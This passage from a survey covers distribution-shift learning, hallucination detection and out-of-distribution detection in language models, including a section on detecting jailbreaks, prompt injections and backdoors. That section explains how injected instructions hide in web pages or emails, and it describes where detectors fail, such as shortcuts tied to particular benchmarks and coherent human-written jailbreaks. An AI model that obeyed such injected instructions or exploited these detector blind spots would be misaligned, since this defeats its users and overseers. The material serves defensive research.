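The main method compares moments, which are averages of the features and of products of a few features, such as the mean of each feature and the correlation of each pair. If the test moments differ from the training moments, the learner rejects the test data. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts labels from the polynomial's sign. This works for classes in which each classifier lies between two low-degree polynomials with only a small gap between them, because matching moments keep that gap small on the test data too.

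The method is fast for some classes if the training data has a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. For other classes, testing for shift is far harder than learning. Ordinary algorithms learn convex sets in m dimensions in time that grows roughly as 2 to the power √m, but Klivans and colleagues proved that any learner of their kind, which also tests for shift, needs 2 to a power proportional to m. For m = 100, ignoring constants, the ordinary algorithms take about a thousand steps and a learner that tests for shift takes about 10³⁰.

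Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, if nothing is assumed about the training distribution, judging a whole test set is as hard as judging each input, although it seems much easier. The equivalence holds up to a reasonable increase in computation. A learner that rejects a test set has found some difference from the training data, which gives a weak signal about each input. Their procedure amplifies this signal by dividing the input space into regions until, in each region, either the learner accepts or nearly all the inputs come from one source, training or test. The system then rejects inputs in the regions that are almost purely test data.

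Because of this equivalence, a known hardness result also applies to whole test sets. Even for halfspaces, which split the input space with a flat boundary, a fast algorithm would solve a learning problem that researchers have been unable to solve for decades. One of two ways around this is to let the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set, which makes halfspaces tractable again. The other is to assume a convenient training distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the first reasonably fast PQ algorithm for rules of the form "A and B, or C and D", assuming the training inputs are uniformly random bit strings.

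### One input at a time

A hospital can't always wait for a large batch of scans before making predictions. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that arrive one at a time. At each step, an opponent either lets through a fresh draw from a clean distribution or replaces it with any input it chooses. The learner predicts or abstains, then sees the correct label but not whether the opponent injected the input. Every wrong prediction counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

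With thresholds, the learner never makes a mistake if it abstains whenever a number lies between the highest known cat and the lowest known dog. A clean input can fall in this gap only if it is closer to the true threshold than all earlier clean inputs on its side, which becomes less likely as more clean inputs arrive. Over 1,000 clean inputs, the expected number of needless abstentions is at most 15. Injected inputs can't add to these abstentions, because their labels are correct and can only narrow the gap.

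This policy is too cautious for richer classes, where some doubt remains about almost every input. Goel and colleagues therefore let the learner risk mistakes from which it would learn a lot. It keeps track of all classifiers that fit the labels so far and measures their variety by the probability that together they can produce every possible labeling of a few random clean inputs. For a new input, it computes how much variety would remain after each possible label. If a lot would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so a mistake eliminates a large part of the variety. The learner rarely abstains on clean inputs under this rule.

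The learner has to know the clean distribution to measure variety. With that knowledge, Goel and colleagues bounded the mistakes over T inputs by d² log T and the expected needless abstentions by 6d, however many inputs the opponent injects. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) removed one factor of d from the bound on mistakes. For d = 10 and a million inputs, its learner makes at most about 480 mistakes and, in expectation, two needless abstentions.

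Not knowing the clean distribution makes the problem much harder. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that the combined number of errors must then grow at least as fast as √T, even for some classes with d = 1. In their construction, a million inputs arrive in 1,000 blocks, each with its own distribution. Only one block is clean, and the learner can't tell which. Each abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being needless, and each prediction has a similar chance of being wrong, so the learner makes hundreds of errors in total whatever it does.

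Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, showed that learning is still possible for every class with a finite VC dimension, as long as the opponent fixes the injected inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then determined the trade-off between mistakes and needless abstentions up to constant factors. Over T inputs, if mistakes grow like T^α, needless abstentions grow like d × T^(1−α). With d = 10 and a million inputs, this allows on the order of 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 needless abstentions, or the reverse.

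The results are weaker against an opponent who adapts to the learner's answers. For linear classifiers with p features, the bounds of Blanchard and colleagues include the term p⁵ log⁵ T. With ten features and a million inputs, that term alone is about 50 billion, far more than the number of inputs, so the theorem is informative only for much longer streams. Work on noisy labels has also barely begun. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) covers random label noise only for thresholds, and only when the clean distribution is known. It also corrects part of the original argument for unknown distributions.

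### Natural and hostile inputs

Neither PQ learning nor sequential abstention requires knowing whether an input is natural or adversarial. Rejectron runs the same steps whether the inputs from Q come from a new scanner or a spammer, and the sequential learner is never told which inputs the opponent injected. Both reject inputs based on how the classifiers that fit the known labels disagree. An ensemble similarly compares a handful of networks, but Rejectron searches the whole class of classifiers for the most damaging disagreement. An input's origin matters only when the learner is evaluated, because only rejections of familiar inputs count against it.

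However, these theories assume that every input has a correct label among the known classes, so the capital letters in the experiment counted as the same classes as the lowercase ones. A fox fits this assumption only if one rephrases the question as "is this a dog?", and the hypothesis class must then contain a classifier that answers correctly for cats, dogs and foxes. In the terms of OOD research, the guarantees cover covariate shift of any size, but new-class shift only after such a rephrasing.

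### The distance to deep networks

The bounds are not useful for networks of realistic size. Suppose a class of networks has a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for networks with tens of millions of weights. Reducing ε to 0.1 in the formula of Goldwasser and colleagues would then require about 20 billion labeled training inputs and as many test inputs.

This number reflects a practical problem. A large network can usually fit all its training photos and still give any labels to a set of other photos. Rejectron would therefore keep finding networks that disagree with h, and it would reject nearly every photo that was not in the training data, including ordinary photos of cats. The search is also difficult, and if training fails to find a network that disagrees with h, one may still exist. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that their simplified method, which only separates test inputs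 from training inputs, may be good enough in some applications, but it lacks the guarantee.

In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) gave the first provably efficient algorithms that accept or reject a test set for neural networks. The networks they studied predict a number instead of a class. The algorithms need no assumptions about how the test inputs are distributed. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth, S-shaped units and suitably bounded training data, the running time grows polynomially. For deeper networks of this kind, the running time includes a factor of 2 to the power of about (log 1/ε)^(t−1), where t is the number of layers of weights and ε is the allowed extra error. If ε is 0.01 and the omitted constants are 1, this factor is 100 for two layers, about 2 × 10¹³ for three and about 10⁸⁸ for four.

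## Whether the three-way division holds for language models

The guarantees from learning theory assume that every input has one correct label, but a language model's prompt usually has many acceptable replies. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the system picks one. The reply is therefore the result of a series of classifications rather than a single one.

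The three questions also apply to language models, in new forms. Users want to know whether a reply is false, which researchers call a hallucination. Developers want to know whether a prompt is unlike the model's training text, and whether someone wrote it to make the model misbehave. An adversarial photo is altered to make the network answer wrongly, but a hostile prompt, such as a request for help building a weapon, succeeds if the answer is right. Even a perfect detector of false replies would therefore miss it.

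### Semantic entropy

A language model can be sure of an answer and still spread its probability over many wordings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different sequences of tokens with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure the spread over meanings:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Their main tests used ten.
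2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model judges this.
3. Treat each group's share of the answers as its probability, and compute the entropy of the shares.

If ten sampled answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning, the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It is 0 if all ten mean the same thing and 2.30 if each means something different. This version needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also uses the probabilities the model gave them, and the two work about equally well.

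The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib acts on may name the right variant in one run and a wrong one in the next.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, and measured how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as different, had 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations gave 0.687. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from another data set. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

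Some of the data sets come with passages that contain the answers. The researchers made the questions harder by leaving these passages out, because the models made too few mistakes with them. Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When some answers gave the exact date a television service launched and others gave only the year, the method counted them as different meanings and wrongly signaled a confabulation.

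Sampling and comparing ten answers takes a lot of computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates semantic entropy from the model's activations with a linear classifier, so it needs no extra samples at run time. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) instead uses a Bayesian estimate to reduce the computation.

### Confident errors and ambiguous questions

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero. This can happen when the training data contains a common misconception, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover such cases. An ensemble also fails to detect a mistake that all its members make.

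Other detectors also perform poorly on these errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested four main types of detector, and all did significantly worse on errors that a model repeats than on errors that vary. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found the same for two signals, agreement between runs and a signal from within a single run. The second result is more informative, because agreement between runs is almost by definition a poor signal of repeated errors. Sampling answers from a second model and checking whether the two models agree may help, but this fails if both learned the same misconception.

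High semantic entropy doesn't always indicate an error either. If someone asks for the name of a French river, ten sampled answers might fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The semantic entropy is then 1.28, higher than in the earlier example, although every answer may be correct. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that correct replies get higher uncertainty scores when a question has several right answers, which makes these replies harder to distinguish from wrong ones.

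Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect, with lower uncertainty scores than questions the model answered wrongly, because a model may settle on one interpretation and answer consistently. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked better on ambiguous questions, but only for some models.

### Selective generation

OOD detection carries over easily to a language model trained for one task, because the model has a fairly clear training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) studied a summarizer fine-tuned on BBC news articles and an English-to-French translation model. When given CNN articles, the summarizer sometimes produced only the sentence "All images are copyrighted".

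The obvious counterpart to the MSP is perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own output a low probability. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4.

Ren and colleagues compared this with distances between activations. They averaged the last-layer activations over all tokens in a text and fitted one bell-shaped distribution to the training texts and another to a broad collection of web text. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the first distribution minus the distance to the second. A text with distances of 120 and 150 scores −30, which marks it as familiar, while one with distances of 180 and 150 scores 30. Subtracting the second distance removes the effect of a text being unusual in general, so the score reflects how unusual it is for this model. The table gives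 the AUROC for distinguishing BBC articles from other texts, with all scores computed from the summaries.

| Source of the texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| News from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
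| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Averaging over tokens discards detail. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses information about individual tokens instead, and reports better detection for both summarization and translation.

The summarizer handles some unfamiliar texts well, so refusing all of them would be wasteful. In selective generation, the system shows its output only when the predicted quality is high enough. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate 400 summaries, a quarter of them from BBC articles, on a scale from 1 to 5, and computed the rank correlation between each score and the ratings.

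| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of both, as percentiles | 0.250 | 0.415 |

This fits the optimal rule for mixed inputs. The distance is almost useless on familiar articles, but when unfamiliar texts are mixed in, it is the better of the two scores, and their sum works better than either alone.

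Legal texts were an exception in the translation tests. The relative distance ranked them as more familiar than the ordinary test data, with an AUROC of 0.355, which counts as a failure because they were labeled as outliers. But they shared many words with the training data and were among the texts the model translated best, so accepting them was right for anyone who wanted good translations.

### Defining the training distribution

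A general-purpose language model is trained on much of the web, so it is hard to say which texts fall outside its training distribution. Companies also rarely publish their training data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the border between in-distribution and OOD inputs as blurry for such models. Researchers have handled this in several ways, so "out-of-distribution" has more than one meaning.

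One approach is to train a small model on data that the researchers control. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter model on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, so that typos were new to it.

Another way to produce OOD inputs is to change the form of the prompt. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), a prompt counts as OOD if, for example, it contains a longer passage than the prompts used to fit the predictor of the model's behavior, or if it is a multiple-choice question with an extra, distracting option. Such prompts are OOD relative to the data used to fit the predictor, but the language model may well have seen many like them in training.

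A developer can also define the distribution by intended use. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* trains a small model on how activations change from layer to layer for texts from the permitted domain, then flags prompts that don't match the pattern. A hospital's chatbot could use this to reject a request for a recipe as outside the hospital's policy, even though the underlying model could probably write a good one.

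Small changes in form can still cause errors. When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words in exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. A lack of typos in the training data can't explain these drops, because web text is full of them. A detector that flags only text unlike web text could therefore miss these prompts.

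### Detecting hostile prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. Most detectors of these attacks belong to one of three types.

- Guard models are separate classifiers that read the prompt. Developers train them on labeled examples of harmful and harmless text.
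- Perturbation methods change the prompt slightly several times and combine the model's responses. They rely on the same idea as feature squeezing, that an attack often stops working after a small change.
- Internal detectors use the model's own computation. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) lists detectors that compare activations with those for known harmless and malicious prompts, detectors that examine gradients, and classifiers trained on activations. A related method, HiddenDetect, measures how closely the activations resemble those for phrases of refusal, according to *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026).

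Detectors that read a model's internal activations are attractive because attackers can phrase the same harmful request in many ways. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found consistent signs of jailbreaks in the activations of several model families. However, *Beyond AUROC* warns that these detectors' scores and thresholds may depend on the reference prompts used to set them.

The choice of test data matters just as much. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 data sets, which it merged into 17 for its main test. Six of these 17 contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can do well by recognizing which data set a prompt came from, much as Lee and Kang found for image detectors. The usual test doesn't reveal this because the training and test prompts come from the same data sets, so the study also leaves out one data set at a time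 during training and tests on that one. Like image detectors, prompt detectors need adaptive tests before anyone can call them secure.

Researchers also differ on whether to flag all jailbreak attempts or only successful ones. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) aims to detect any attempt, whether or not the model would have complied. It uses uncertainty in a new way, by computing the entropy of the next-token probabilities at several intermediate layers after each token in the prompt. It then uses how the entropy changes over the prompt to distinguish attacks from ordinary requests.

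### Treating attacks as unfamiliar text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that hostile prompts are OOD by definition, because they must depart from ordinary language to work. If so, a detector needs only examples of safe prompts. Their detector uses three text encoders to convert each prompt into lists of numbers, measures where the prompt lies relative to its neighbors among about 40,000 safe prompts, and flags it if these measurements are unusual.

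The table compares one version of this detector with the guard model PolyGuard and with ViM adapted to text. It gives the AUROC for distinguishing each data set from safe prompts.

| Data set | Typicality detector | PolyGuard | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 0.994 | 0.783 | 0.597 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 0.879 | 0.474 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.867 | 0.334 |
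| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.790 | 0.403 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.860 | 0.337 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 0.850 | 0.144 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.807 | 0.217 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.801 | 0.157 |

The excellent results in the first two rows may partly reflect a difference in style. The safe prompts are instructions to a chatbot, while the offensive texts come from social media. The comparison includes no harmless social media posts, which might look atypical too.

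The last four rows are evidence against the claim that hostile prompts are always unusual. PolyGuard, which was trained on harmful examples, did better on all four. A harmful request can be a short, grammatical sentence that is unusual only in what it asks for. In the last six rows, ViM scored the hostile prompts as more ordinary than the safe ones.

Ganguly and colleagues also tested the detector on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, its two versions wrongly flagged 22% and 25% of the harmless ones, compared with 15% for the guard model Llama Guard 3.

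### One signal for several problems

Researchers have also adapted OOD detection methods to find hallucinations. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) adapts a statistical procedure and avoids activations, because users of many commercial models can't see them. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each next token as a class and apply modified OOD scores to it. Their method uses a single sample and no extra training, and they report strong results on reasoning tasks, where earlier hallucination detectors were less effective.

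Activations are the most obvious candidate for a signal that covers all three problems. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes several scores that require only trusted examples. One is the Mahalanobis distance at each layer. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This score counts the features that are active on the new input but were never active on trusted data.

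Suresh and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study both typos and jailbreaks. Their score, which is unrelated to the energy score for images, is

reconstruction error / typical error + Σ strength × log((1 − p)/p)

where the sum covers all active features, and p is the share of training examples on which a feature is active. A feature that is active on half of the examples adds nothing, while one that is active on 1% adds 4.6 times its strength. In the small model trained on stories, typos in half the words raised the average score from 528 to 569. On texts with typos in a fifth of the words, the score had almost no correlation with either entropy or the Mahalanobis distance (below 0.09 in size), so the three can't all be measuring the same kind of unfamiliarity.

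In Llama 3.1 8B, successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of the 100 features most closely associated with jailbreak success, while failed ones activated 5.3. Choosing the features by their link to success automatically produces some of this gap, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall. The comparison includes no ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise.

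Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, ran a broader test on four open models. For every problem, they used the same two kinds of features, the activations in selected layers and the number of strongly active units in each of those layers. Average accuracy was 97% for jailbreaks, 83% for hallucinations and 92% for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training.

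These figures come from a separate classifier for each problem, trained on examples of that problem. They show that the activations contain information about all three, which is a weaker result than detecting all three with one score and one threshold. The hallucination test used correct and incorrect answers from existing data sets, so it didn't measure whether the detector catches errors in the model's own replies. In the jailbreak test, the training and test attacks came from the same four sources. An existing detector based on gradients caught 41% of one type of attack and none of another. The more detailed version of the new detector caught over 99% of both, but its training data included both types.

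*LEMON* (2026) uses one method to detect both hallucinations and jailbreaks. The method uses attention maps, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token. Its monitors are meant to work on language models they weren't trained on. In one hallucination test, the AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.538 for the best alternative. For jailbreaks, the researchers added the same string of characters to every harmful request. A monitor could pass this test by recognizing the string, so success would be weak evidence that it can detect other attacks.

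Even a detector designed for several kinds of attack needs testing on each. *UniGuardian* (2025) covers prompt injections, backdoors and adversarial changes to the text. It also includes a test on human-written jailbreaks, which are coherent and contain no strange strings. Asking a language model to detect them gave an AUROC of only 0.545 to 0.554.

### Uncertainty in a conversation

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) questions whether the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty suits language models that interact with people. It begins with definitions of epistemic uncertainty that conflict even for simple classifiers. Suppose a learner has ruled out every model but two, one certain of "cat" and the other of "dog". If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between models, as in the entropy split, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of models not yet ruled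 out, it is close to zero. If it means distance from the training data, the example doesn't determine it.

Conversation also makes it harder to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, and no amount of training can reveal which one the user means, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the model can ask, and the reply removes the uncertainty, which makes it look epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that whether the uncertainty is called aleatoric or epistemic depends on whether someone intends to ask. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous in some way.

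They propose research on three topics instead: uncertainty about what the user wants, how to choose follow-up questions, and how to explain in words which answers remain possible and why. *Why Don't You Know?* supports the first proposal, because it found low uncertainty scores for ambiguous questions, and a detector based on those scores would not prompt a clarifying question.

The case made by Kirchhof and colleagues is weaker where it relies on the near-perfect correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found between estimates of the two uncertainties. Paplhám and colleagues later objected that the true values may be correlated too. Kirchhof and colleagues also discuss several replies to their position. The old terms are still useful during training, for example in choosing which data to label. A model might learn when to ask a question from records of past conversations alone, though it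 could then ask for something the user has already told it. And a program that decides automatically whether to show an answer needs a number to compare with a threshold, which a written explanation doesn't provide.

Selective generation can still be used if the last reply is right, because it needs an estimate of quality but doesn't need to identify which kind of uncertainty lowered it. But most such estimates cover a single answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) observes that most research still tests isolated questions, while agents carry out long tasks with tools and users. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the whole task has a 67% chance of success. An agent that checks its work or asks the user along the way could do better, so a score computed before the first step isn't enough to determine how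 far to trust the result.
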